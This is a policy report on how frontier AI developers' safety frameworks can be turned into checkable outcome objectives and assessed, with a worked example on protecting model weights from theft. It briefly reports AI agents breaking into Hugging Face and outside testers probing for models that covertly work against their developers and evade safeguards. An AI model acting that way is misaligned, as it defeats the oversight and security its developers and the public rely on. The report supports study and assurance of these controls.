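# Assurance of published frontier AI safety frameworks: outcome objectives, self-assessment and independent review

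## What safety frameworks promise and who can check them

A safety framework is a document in which a developer, a company that builds highly capable AI models, states how it will identify, assess and limit the severe risks those models may create. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Most frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks and models that act autonomously, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risk. A minority also cover other risks, such as large-scale discrimination.

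### What a framework contains

The central commitment in most frameworks is conditional. If a model proves able to do something dangerous, the developer will put certain protections in place before going further. The level of ability that triggers the commitment is called a capability threshold. OpenAI, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets two for each risk it tracks. A model reaches "High" when it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, for example by giving a novice real help in making a known biological weapon, and OpenAI must then have safeguards ready before release. It reaches "Critical" when it could open routes to harm that did not exist before, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development as well. In *Path to Astra*, a post of 1 September 2026, OpenAI placed a model at the Critical level for the first time. Its reason was that Astra, with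 the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Frameworks also describe evaluations to determine which thresholds a model has crossed, and two kinds of protection. Safeguards on use stop customers from accessing dangerous abilities. Security measures protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

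METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve included safeguards on use, and all but Naver's included measures to secure model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, eight gave conditions for halting development, and seven stated an intention to test for the full extent of a model's capabilities. All twelve also addressed accountability, but METR counts intentions under that heading, so not all twelve companies necessarily have a working oversight body. Such a body may also consist of the company's own managers. The four people whom G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, named to its Frontier AI Governance Board in 2025 were all its own officers, including the general counsel and the head of technology risk. G42 also committed to annual external reviews.

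### From one policy to twelve

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects every public version of developers' frontier AI safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first on 19 September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Also in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies committed to publishing a framework, a number that later rose to twenty. The next two to publish were Naver, a Korean internet company, and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models. Seven more developers published within about two weeks in February 2025: Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Cohere and NVIDIA. Zhu's list still contained only these twelve developers in September 2026.

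The count depends slightly on which documents are included. In an earlier index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR noted that IBM had summarised its existing practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and listed Mistral AI and Zhipu AI among the Seoul signatories that had published no framework. None of the Chinese signatories had kept the commitment when AI Frontiers published *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, although the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab had published its own risk management framework with the consultancy Concordia AI. Including that framework brings the count to thirteen.

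Since early 2025, developers have mainly been revising their existing frameworks. Six of the twelve developers issued new versions between February and July 2026, and Anthropic issued five of those versions. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it (WSGR Data Advisor, 2025, *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers*). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks something similar of its signatories.

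### Testing, grading, reviewing, auditing

Journalists use the term "independent assessment" for at least four kinds of outside scrutiny, which are meant to answer different questions.

Testing a model means running it and recording what it can do, or how well its safeguards hold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the firms under assessment, describes outside testers who re-run a developer's evaluations, use their own methods, or attack the safeguards as a criminal might. The result applies to one model under the conditions of the test. It does not show whether the developer secures the model's weights, and it may never become public. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the United States government tests new models under a voluntary scheme with confidential standards, and neither side has to release the results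 or even confirm that a review took place.

Outsiders can grade a published framework from its text alone. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all twelve frameworks against the same criteria. The median score was about 18 per cent, and a company that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would still score only 54 per cent. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies more broadly, found the newer frameworks fuller but "with weak teeth", noting that some lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear decision-making authority. Such grades are useful to anyone who wants better frameworks, but a developer could earn a high one for a framework it doesn't follow.

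Reviewing adherence means comparing the developer's conduct with each commitment in its framework. This requires records, interviews and access, and without them the reviewer has to ask the company. The Future of Life Institute surveyed developers for its *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), in which the top mark, for a framework "substantially implemented", is based on the developer's own response.

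An audit of a company is broader than an adherence review, though it may include one. The auditor examines the whole system of control, including who has authority to stop a release, whether the records are reliable, and whether bad news reaches the board. The White House Accord of 29 September 2026, a voluntary agreement signed by six companies, moves towards this kind of audit. It calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work as intended, and a board committee to oversee the findings. As *Trump's AI Accord* in the National Law Review notes, the agreement contains no technical standards for what the auditor must test, and it names no auditors.

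OpenAI's first engagements under the accord, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes them, do not check OpenAI's conduct against its Preparedness Framework. Apollo Research will look for models that covertly work against their developers, and will examine whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect them. METR will assess alignment (whether a model does as it should) and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. All of this work may be valuable, but it is easily mistaken for a check against the framework.

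### Who does the checking

How much weight each of these activities carries depends on who performs it. A developer can check itself, and an internal audit team is still part of the developer even if it reports to the board. An outside party may have a stake in the result, for example as an investor, a cloud company that resells the model, or a customer that has already built its product on it. An independent third party has no such stake. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a version of the usual test, under which evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

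In practice, the term "third party" has a looser meaning. The Frontier Model Forum applies it to outside experts who design tests for a developer's internal use, and its chapter on third-party testing also includes the developer's own staff if they are sufficiently independent. Goodfire will publish what it finds at OpenAI, but the "primary audience" for its work is OpenAI's own researchers. Assessors can also have interests that aren't financial. METR says it introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. It advised G42 on the text of one, and it now assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI. Few organisations have a comparable record of expertise, but that record also gives METR some reason to hope that frameworks work.

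Outside evaluators matter because the public cannot see all the evidence. Anthropic argues that some safety-relevant information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it gives evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. In October 2026 it began giving a METR team employee-like access. Readers of METR's report then trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement only if METR is competent, free to publish and able to see what it needs.

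### Adherence and adequacy

Adherence is whether a developer follows its safety framework. Adequacy is whether following the framework would keep risk acceptably low. Showing that a developer adheres to its framework does not show that the framework is adequate, or the reverse.

xAI's framework supplies a neat case, which Zhu records. Until June 2026 xAI's criterion for deploying a system was a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a test of whether models lie. Anyone with the test could check adherence in an afternoon. Whether a model that lies slightly less than half the time is safe to deploy is another matter. xAI then replaced the number with a qualitative judgement that each risk is "acceptable", and now an outsider can hardly check adherence either.

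A developer's adherence to its framework is easier to assess than the framework's adequacy, because the developer has written down what it must adhere to, and there is no agreed standard for adequacy. California's duty to comply, as worded, applies to whatever the developer wrote. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that companies set their thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification, so a reviewer judging whether a threshold is low enough has little reasoning to examine.

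Developers also change the commitments against which their adherence is judged. Zhu traced 392 material changes across eight revisions for which the developer had published some account of what it changed. For 64 per cent of the changes, a reader of that account could not have learned both that the particular commitment had changed and in which direction. Among changes to existing commitments, three in four weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. The exact shares are uncertain because language models did much of the coding and no second human checked it, but the overall direction held when other models recoded a sample. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it moved its commitments on security audits to a separate compliance document, and its account of the revision did not connect the two. A reviewer of weight protection who worked from the new policy alone would have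 missed those commitments.

### Three stages

A framework becomes checkable in three stages, each using the output of the previous one. Protecting model weights is one example.

An assessment starts with the framework's text and a threat model, which describes who might do harm and how. METR found developers committing to protect weights against "increasingly sophisticated adversaries". Nobody could pass or fail a commitment worded that way, so the developer or a standard-setter first has to turn it into an outcome objective, which states the result to be achieved but leaves the means open. For example, the objective could be that a well-funded criminal group cannot obtain a copy of the weights. Each objective also needs indicators, which are observable signs that it is met, partly met or not met. One indicator might be that a hired team, given a fixed time and budget, tries to steal the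 weights and fails.

In a self-assessment, the developer uses the indicators to judge whether it has met the objective, and gives the evidence for its judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is one published example. It divides its case on misaligned models into numbered claims, lists weight security among the measures that block harmful actions, and includes a section on limitations. Without an objective, even generous disclosure is hard to interpret. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had postponed training its next model from November 2026 to January, partly to strengthen the safeguards around its weights, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had announced that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues. That number could mean that the weights had been badly exposed or that Anthropic looked harder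 than anyone else, and it isn't enough on its own to show whether an attempt to steal the weights would now fail.

In independent assurance, an assessor outside the developer examines the objective, the indicators, and the self-assessment with its evidence, and runs its own tests where it can. The assessor then issues a conclusion that others may rely on, states how much confidence it deserves, and lists the evidence the assessor needed but could not get. Faults in earlier steps weaken later ones. If the objective is vague, the developer cannot fail its own assessment, and the assessor can confirm only that some work took place. The review can also improve earlier steps, because an assessor who finds that an indicator measures nothing gives the developer a reason to rewrite that indicator.

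There are two reasons for the usual order. First, assessors need criteria, because without them a review is one expert's opinion against another's. Second, assessors take time to train. The Frontier Model Forum reports that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models, that accreditation is at an early stage, and that few people combine AI skills with knowledge of biosecurity or cybersecurity. The Forum is an industry body and has some interest in a slow timetable, but the shortage it describes is plausible.

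In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argues that mature risk management could take decades, so companies should publish rough commitments early and improve them through use rather than wait until each stage is complete. On that view, vagueness in a first version is acceptable, and it is more useful for critics to ask how often a company revises and whether it resolves its open questions. Practice has been closer to his advice than to completing the stages in order. By November 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had assessors working inside the company or about to start, while the objectives against which an assessor might judge them remained mostly unwritten. Early reviews of this kind can train assessors and expose bad criteria, but they are a poor basis for telling the public that a developer has passed.

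### Who relies on the result

People who read a conclusion about weight protection have different decisions to make. Members of the public have no contract with the developer and cannot inspect its evidence, so they need to know in plain terms whether someone without a stake has examined it and what that person was unable to see. A hospital or bank that builds on a model needs to know whether the conclusion covers the version it uses and how long it stays valid. An insurer has to set a price, so it wants the likelihood and size of losses in a form it can compare between developers. It will not get that soon because, as the Frontier Model Forum concedes, the lack of technical standards makes even test results hard to compare.

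Before approving a release, a board needs to know whether management's account is true and which problems remain open. Governments need adherence findings to enforce the law and adequacy findings to decide whether the law requires enough. They need these findings to include details that are too dangerous to publish. Many governments could not produce either kind of finding themselves. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found most of them weaker in evaluation, verification and compliance than in institutions and organisation. Fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

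## Stating a framework as outcomes that can be checked

A finding that a developer protects its model weights is useful to a board, an insurer or a government only if the developer could have failed the assessment. That depends largely on how the developer worded its commitment. Regulators of food, chemicals and nuclear power have faced the same drafting problem, and their experience applies reasonably well to AI frameworks.

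### Measures, results and processes

A commitment can prescribe a measure, require a result, or require a process for managing the risk. For example, a commitment to protect model weights might prescribe that every employee with access logs in with a physical security key. It might instead require that a criminal group cannot obtain a copy. Or it might require the developer to work out how a thief could reach the weights, plan a defence against each route, carry out the plan and review it every year.

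Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, explain when each form suits a regulator. Prescribed measures work best when firms operate in similar ways and their technology is stable, because one measure can then suit them all. Required results work best when the regulator can cheaply measure the result, or something closely correlated with it, and firms are then free to find the least costly way of achieving it. The case for requiring a process is strongest where firms differ and the result is hard to measure, because firms know more than the regulator about their own risks and a process rule makes them use that knowledge.

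American meat inspectors, for example, had long relied on looking at and smelling carcasses, which does not reveal microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring each plant to find the points in its own production where it could control contamination, set a limit for each, and record what it did when something exceeded the limit. Inspectors can read those records and take their own samples.

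Frontier AI changes quickly, and nobody can readily measure how close a model has come to causing a catastrophe, so developers have mostly promised to follow processes. But a firm may plan badly or ignore its plan. Coglianese and Lazer model a firm that first decides whether to plan, at a cost *C*, and then whether to carry out the plan, for a payoff *M* that it learns only by planning. Without regulation, the firm plans if its expected payoff, *E(M)*, is greater than *C*, and carries out the plan if *M* is greater than zero. Sometimes a regulator need only require planning, because the firm then discovers measures that pay for themselves. Massachusetts relied on this when it required heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan reductions but not to make them. About 80 per cent of the facilities in one survey still reported carrying out at least some of their planned projects.

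Protecting model weights as well as the public would want probably costs a developer more than it returns. The developer loses trade secrets if the weights are stolen, but other people bear most of the harm if criminals misuse the model. When planning and implementation both cost a firm more than they return, which Coglianese and Lazer think is the most common situation, the regulator has to enforce both. Enforcing only implementation can backfire, because a firm that must carry out whatever it plans has a reason to plan less and to hide options that would help the public at its own expense. California's requirement that developers comply with their published frameworks may have a similar effect, since developers choose what to promise.

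*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett et al., 2024) distinguishes rules from principles by how specific they are. A speed limit is a rule, and an instruction to "drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle. Rules are usually easier to verify and cheaper to enforce, but whoever writes them has to know which behaviour reduces the risk. Principles leave that decision to the firm, which tends to know more than the regulator but may not want what the regulator wants. The paper groups outcome-based and management-based regulation with principles because all are less specific than rules, though it notes that some scholars see real differences between them.

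Those differences matter for safety frameworks because a required result can be specific. No developer could clearly fail the paper's example of a principle, "Frontier AI systems should be safe and secure". A commitment that a hired team with a million dollars and three months will fail to copy the weights also states a result and leaves the means open, but a developer would clearly fail it if the team copied the weights.

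Schuett and colleagues would keep any legal requirement to have a safety framework abstract for now. They argue that many of the risks are poorly understood, that experts disagree about which safeguards suit which capabilities, and that most of the expertise is inside the companies. They place requirements for security controls nearer the middle of the range between abstract and specific. Attacks specific to AI are uncertain and good controls depend on implementation details, but national security specialists already know a great deal about protecting secrets from capable thieves. Protecting model weights therefore suits written indicators better than most of what a framework covers.

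### Why a clean record proves little

A simpler rule, forbidding the theft of weights and fining any developer that suffers one, would make it hard to tell poor defences from excellent ones because such thefts are rare. If a developer's defences were so poor that thieves had a 5 per cent chance of success each year, it would still have about a 60 per cent chance of going ten years without a theft (0.95^10 ≈ 0.6). Its record over that decade would then be the same as that of a developer with excellent defences.

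Pooling the industry's record would provide only limited evidence that theft is unlikely. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a developer's yearly chance of theft is below 1 per cent would require about 300 developer-years without a theft. The twelve developers with published frameworks would take 25 years to accumulate that record, and by then both the defences and the thieves would have changed. The calculation also holds only if developers notice every theft. Copying the weights leaves the original in place, so a developer may not discover the theft for a long time, if ever.

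Punishment after the event is limited because, as Schuett and colleagues point out, the costs of a severe failure could exceed what a developer can pay. American chemical regulators faced a similar problem after the 1984 Bhopal accident, which killed more than 2,000 people. According to Coglianese and Lazer, the workplace safety regulator responded with a process rule in 1992. Firms had to analyse what could go wrong in each hazardous process, write procedures to prevent it, and have their compliance audited every three years.

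For weights, an assessor has to rely on what can be observed before any theft, such as who has access or how a simulated attack went. Too few thefts are known to show statistically how well these signs predict a real one. Their value therefore depends on an argument connecting them to the outcome, which someone has to write down.

### The Seoul commitments

Companies promised in Seoul to publish their frameworks as part of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024. The text, as reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024), has three outcomes with eight numbered paragraphs beneath them.

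Under Outcome 1, companies "effectively identify, assess and manage risks". They are to assess risks across a model's life, including before deployment (paragraph I). They are also to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how they chose them (paragraph II). They say how they will keep risks within those thresholds, including through "robust security controls for unreleased model weights" (paragraph III), and what they will do if a model reaches a threshold (paragraph IV). They also commit to keep improving at all of this (paragraph V).

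Outcome 2 is accountability. Under its only paragraph, VI, companies commit to adhere to paragraphs I to V and to assign the people and resources to do so. Outcome 3 is transparency. Under paragraph VII, companies should publish how they are implementing the commitments, unless publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share the unpublished details with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

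Most of these are processes, despite the heading "outcome". Meeting Outcome 1 depends almost entirely on what counts as "effectively", and the text gives no test for that. The firmest promise is in paragraph IV, where companies undertake not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. A closing note adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. Yet paragraph IV also allows companies to go ahead if "they assess" that the remaining risk is low enough. A company could therefore clearly break the promise only after judging its own model too risky.

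Paragraph VIII bears most directly on independent assurance. Companies must explain "how, if at all" governments, academics, civil society and the public are involved in judging the risks of their models, the adequacy of their framework, and their adherence to it. The paragraph distinguished adequacy from adherence in 2024, before most developers had a framework to assess. But a company can comply in full by stating that no outsider checks its adherence. The paragraph is still of some use, because a company that omits the matter has broken its commitment, and one that admits to having no outside check has given readers important information.

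### Commitments a developer could fail

One can test any commitment by asking what evidence would show that the developer had broken it. The commitments in developers' frameworks vary in how well they pass this test.

G42 has committed to annual external reviews, and anyone with the company's records could check whether one took place each year. But a superficial review would meet the commitment, and so would one that found serious failings that the company then ignored.

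If OpenAI released a model rated High without safeguards, it would clearly have broken its 2025 framework. It would be much harder to settle whether safeguards were good enough, or whether a model should have been rated higher, because OpenAI makes both judgements itself.

xAI gave up a commitment it could fail, its lenient limit on dishonest answers, for one it can hardly fail, since xAI itself decides which risks are "acceptable".

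The promise to protect weights against "increasingly sophisticated adversaries" has a different defect, because it does not specify which adversaries it covers. After a theft, the developer could reply that the thieves were more sophisticated than those it had in mind, and nothing in the wording would prove it wrong.

In these examples, the developers are precise about dates and procedures but vague about safety outcomes. The sample is small, but the theory predicts the same pattern, because a developer can be sure of holding a review but not of preventing a theft. Better drafting would make the developer state in advance what it would count as failure, though the uncertainty would remain.

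### A framework built from outcomes

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the national technical authority on cyber security, offers a fully developed model in its framework for organisations that provide essential services. An organisation can use the framework to assess itself, and a regulator or outside firm can use the same text to assess the organisation.

The NCSC's *Cyber Assessment Framework 4.0* starts with four objectives: managing security risk, protecting against attack, detecting security events, and minimising the impact of incidents. The objectives break down into 14 principles, and the principles into 41 "contributing outcomes". Each outcome has a table of indicators of good practice, sorted into columns for "achieved", "not achieved" and, in some cases, "partially achieved".

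For example, the objective of protecting against attack includes a principle on identity and access control. One of that principle's contributing outcomes is that the organisation closely manages privileged users (people such as administrators who have unusual powers over a system). An organisation that hasn't reviewed its list of privileged users recently, for example within the last 12 months, has not achieved the outcome. To achieve it partially, the organisation must, among other things, require strong authentication for all privileged users and check their activity at least once a year. To achieve it fully, it must also give them separate accounts for privileged work and be able to issue rights that expire.

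An organisation normally fails an outcome if any statement in the "not achieved" column is true of it, and normally passes only if every statement in the "achieved" column is true. Partial achievement has to bring a definite security benefit, and should mean "more than giving credit for doing something vaguely relevant". If none of the failing statements is true but some of the required statements aren't true either, the assessor has to use judgement.

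A target profile lists which of the 41 outcomes an organisation must achieve fully, which partially, and which don't apply. The NCSC suggests basing profiles on the kind of attacker an organisation should withstand, such as one with basic or moderate capability, but leaves the choice to the body that oversees each sector. The UK government's *Independent Assurance Review Report* (2026), a specimen for reviews of government departments, assesses a fictional ministry against a profile called Baseline. According to Local Digital's *Answers to your questions about the CAF for local government*, councils would move to version 4.0 of the CAF from September 2026, with a profile set for local government.

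The NCSC writes the outcomes, an overseer sets the target, and the organisation chooses how to meet it. This division of labour is the most obvious thing AI developers lack, since a developer that writes its own safety framework usually does all three.

### Protecting weights, outcome by outcome

The same method can turn a typical promise into one an assessor could check. An example is the commitment "weights of models above the cyber threshold are protected against theft by organised criminals". Before anyone writes indicators for it, the developer has to define three of its terms. It has to list the models above the threshold, including unreleased ones, and say what counts as theft, for instance any copy complete enough to run. It also has to describe the criminals by their budget, skills and patience, and by whether they would bribe an employee.

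The table divides the commitment into five contributing outcomes. It is an illustration and not an official standard, but it follows the pattern of the NCSC's tables on access control and stored data. As in those tables, an outcome fails if any statement under "not met" is true, and any other rating requires every statement under its heading to be true.

| Contributing outcome | Not met | Partly met | Met |
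|---|---|---|---|
| The developer knows where every copy of the weights is | It has no complete list, or staff find a copy missing from the list | It lists all copies and everyone with access, and checks the list once a year | It updates the list whenever a copy moves, includes copies held by cloud providers, and deletes copies nobody needs |
| Only people and systems that need the weights can reach them | Staff share accounts, or keep their access after changing jobs | Every user has an individual account with strong authentication, and managers review access once a year | In addition, access expires automatically, managers review it every six months, and no single person can authorise a bulk copy |
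| An intruder cannot take a usable copy out | Anyone with access can download unencrypted weights | The developer encrypts stored weights and limits outgoing traffic, but has little evidence that either control works | Recent tests show that both controls work, even against an administrator |
| The developer notices an attempt in time to stop it | Nobody monitors access to the weights | Staff monitor access records but do not compare them with other records | Staff compare the records, and in unannounced drills they stop the copying before it finishes |
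| The defences as a whole withstand a realistic attack | No outside team has tried to steal the weights, or one succeeded and the route is still open | An outside team failed, but the developer had ruled out some methods, such as deceiving staff | An outside team with the resources and methods of the defined criminals failed, and reported every route it tried |

The simulated attack in the last row most directly tests whether the weights can be stolen. If the hired team steals them, the developer has not met its commitment, even if it has met the first four outcomes. Those outcomes are still needed because the team might perform poorly, and it can attack only the copies it knows about. A developer that doesn't know where all its copies are could pass the test while some of them remain easy to steal.

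A sensible profile would require "met" on all five for models above the threshold, but might require only "partly met" on some for less capable models. The same indicators would probably be too weak against the intelligence service of a large state, and the developer would need stricter ones.

In the row on taking a copy out, partly met and met differ in the evidence required. The NCSC makes the same distinction for stored data. An organisation with "limited or no confidence" in the robustness of its encryption has only partially achieved the outcome. Full achievement requires "justified confidence", even if the encryption is the same, so an assessor cannot distinguish the two levels just by confirming that the encryption is switched on.

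### From indicators to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. Schuett and colleagues mention safety cases as a way for developers to disclose their safety measures, and as something a regulator could require in advance. In the argument, the developer explains why meeting the indicators should make theft unlikely, which readers can't learn from good marks alone.

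For the weights, the objective would be that the defined criminal group cannot obtain a usable copy during the next six months. The argument might begin with the claim that the group could get in only by breaking in from outside, using an insider, or going through a supplier such as a cloud provider. For each route, the developer then argues that its controls would either keep the group from the weights or expose the attempt before the copying finished. Evidence supports each step. For the insider route, for example, it includes access records and the rule against anyone copying the weights alone, while drill results help show whether staff would react in time.

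The scope limits the claim to specific models, sites and attackers, and sets the date on which the case expires. If the developer starts running the model in a new data centre in the fourth month, someone has to extend the case before it covers that site.

This layout lets a critic name the step that fails and the evidence that would repair it. For example, the list of routes may be incomplete, or the drill may have taken place before the developer replaced its monitoring system. If the hired team was not allowed to approach staff, its failure is little evidence of whether bribery would work, and the insider branch needs other support. Anthropic's risk report already takes a similar form, with numbered claims. The company writing a safety case still wants to reach a particular conclusion, and its argument can be wrong even if it is well organised.

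### Do indicators turn into checklists?

Critics of indicators expect developers to work through the list and lose sight of preventing theft. There is some precedent for this concern. Schuett and colleagues count box-ticking and the hunt for loopholes among the standard faults of specific rules, and cite Volkswagen, which fitted diesel cars with software that cut emissions during official tests. They also describe how American nuclear regulators moved away from detailed requirements from the 1990s, after finding that these burdened operators without reliably preventing major accidents such as the one at Three Mile Island. AI developers may be able to game indicators more easily than companies subject to outside rules, because they can write the indicators themselves.

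The NCSC's indicators are meant to inform expert judgement. They are not exhaustive, they may not apply word for word to every organisation, and an assessor can accept a different measure that serves the same purpose. Under the NCSC's scoring, an organisation can fail almost mechanically, but an expert can always object to a pass. This asymmetry seems right for model weights, because a company that cannot say where the copies of its weights are has failed, whatever else it does well.

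Relying on assessors' judgement also has drawbacks. It requires experts, who are scarce, and makes results harder to compare between developers. It also allows an assessor who is friendly to the developer to be lenient. Requiring assessors to record why they departed from an indicator would limit this leniency, because a later reviewer could examine their reasons.

The simulated attack is the best protection against hollow compliance because it tests whether hired attackers can steal the weights, regardless of which requirements the developer has met on paper. A developer could still cheat, as Volkswagen did on emissions tests, by tightening its defences only for the month of the test. The assessor should therefore choose the date and keep it from the staff who guard the weights.

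## How developers assess themselves, and how reliable that is

Before any outside review, a developer judges for itself whether it meets its objectives. Readers can rely on that judgement only to the extent that they know who at the company made it, who was free to dispute it, and how much of it the company published.

### From scope to publication

The assessment team first decides what the assessment will cover and what date it will describe. For weight protection, the scope is a list of models, the places that hold copies of them, and the suppliers with access to those places. The date matters because access lists change weekly. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a Risk Report describes the company's models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. The report has to cover every publicly deployed model, but it has to cover an unreleased model only if that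 model's risks from misalignment or automated research are significantly greater than those in earlier reports. That limit suits a report on misalignment better than one on theft, since a thief may want an unreleased model as much as a released one.

Next the team gathers evidence, preferably records that a system produced during normal operation. If a manager claims that access reviews happen every six months, the evidence is the last two reviews and the list of accounts that staff closed as a result. Sometimes the only evidence available is opinion. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace its entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) points out that this judgement depended mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model.

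The people who run the controls usually give the first ratings, because they know how the controls work. They should mark each indicator true or false before rating the outcome, so that a general impression of good security doesn't lead them to overlook a weakness.

They also record exceptions, meaning any account, site or period in which a control did not operate. Anthropic (2026) still lists four from its 2024 review of its first year under the policy. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late. It had changed its autonomy tests without updating the policy, which could be read as requiring an update. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the safety margin mentioned in the policy. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. In three of the four cases, its response included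 changing the policy, for example by extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six. There was a decent argument for the longer interval, because rushing makes tests worse. But a company that writes its own rules can always close an exception by changing the rule, so it's worth checking whether it changed the rule or its practice.

Someone outside the product team then tries to lower the ratings. This person should have the same evidence as the team and no stake in the release date, and their objections should reach the decision-maker unedited. Anthropic (2025) tried a version of this with a pilot risk report. The company gave METR and an internal Stress-Testing Team the text it had redacted from the public version, asked both to comment on the redactions and the argument, and revised the report after reading their reviews.

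Whoever signs the result should have the power to order fixes and should see the ratings from both before and after they were challenged. The developer publishes the result last. It has good reason not to reveal an unfixed security weakness to thieves, but it can publish the rating, the date by which it expects to fix the weakness, and a note that it has withheld the details.

### A rating sheet for model weights

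Suppose a developer has promised to protect the weights of its two most capable models against theft by organised criminals, and has split the promise into the five outcomes set out earlier. Its target is a rating of "met" on all five. The invented sheet below shows its position on 30 June.

| Outcome | Evidence | Security team's rating | Rating after challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer knows where every copy is | Its list of 31 copies, nine of them at a cloud provider, matches a scan of all storage. Staff update the list at every move and have deleted six copies nobody needed | Met | Met |
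| Only people and systems that need the weights can reach them | All 212 users have individual accounts and hardware keys. Managers reviewed access in December and June. Nobody can authorise a bulk copy alone. Access expires after 30 days for 198 users, but never for 14 engineers at the cloud provider | Met | Partly met |
| An intruder cannot take a usable copy out | In May a tester with an administrator's rights could neither decrypt the weights nor get them past the limit on outgoing traffic | Met | Met |
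| The developer notices an attempt in time | Staff compare access records with network records. In two unannounced drills they stopped the copying at 3 and 11 per cent | Met | Met |
| The defences withstand a realistic attack | A hired team with the criminals' assumed budget and methods failed over twelve weeks, and reported all 17 routes it tried | Met | Met |

The security team rated access as "met" because company policy requires all access to expire. The challenger, an internal auditor, asked for the list of accounts instead of relying on the policy. The list showed 14 engineers whose access had no end date, because the cloud provider's software could not set one. Automatic expiry is one of the indicators for "met", so the rating fell.

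The exception record lists the accounts and how long the problem has existed, and makes one manager responsible for fixing it by 30 September. Until then, someone confirms every week that each of the 14 engineers still needs access. The extra risk may be small, since an engineer who kept access too long would still face the encryption and the rule that no one may copy the weights alone. An executive could reasonably accept that risk for three months, but should sign a statement that the developer has missed its target. Publishing the result as "four out of five" would be misleading, because a thief can target the weakest control.

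The auditor also checks whether the hired attackers tried the cloud provider's accounts. If they hadn't, the "met" rating in the last row would come from a test that skipped the weakest known route. Their report lists two attempts through the provider, so the rating stands.

The controls on this sheet resemble those that developers describe. For unreleased weights, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption, multi-factor authentication, approval by more than one person and detailed logging. In 2024, Anthropic published plans for temporary access that requires a hardware key and a colleague's approval, and for fake weights to lure intruders. Neither list includes how well each control works or where it doesn't apply, and the invented developer's problem appeared in the columns that record this information.

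### Who rates, who can object and what comes out

At Anthropic, subject experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report, and other staff comment on gaps in its method and evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate. After that decision, the report and the internal comments go to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors and whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic needs their approval only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks.

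Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months and discloses where it has redacted something. It commits to showing the unredacted version to at least 200 employees, any of whom would notice if the public version misrepresented it. Staff can also report breaches of the policy anonymously, including to someone who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. An employee who thinks a risk rating is too low therefore has several ways to say so, but the two people who can overrule the objection are the ones who run the company and its safety policy. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but the review covers only whether the company followed the policy's main procedures, "not substantive outcomes". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, similarly concludes that the reports improve transparency but still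 rely largely on the company's own account.

OpenAI has two frameworks. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. Senior management can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI (2026) added the Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to explain how it complies with Californian and European rules, but says the *Preparedness Framework* is still the foundation of its approach.

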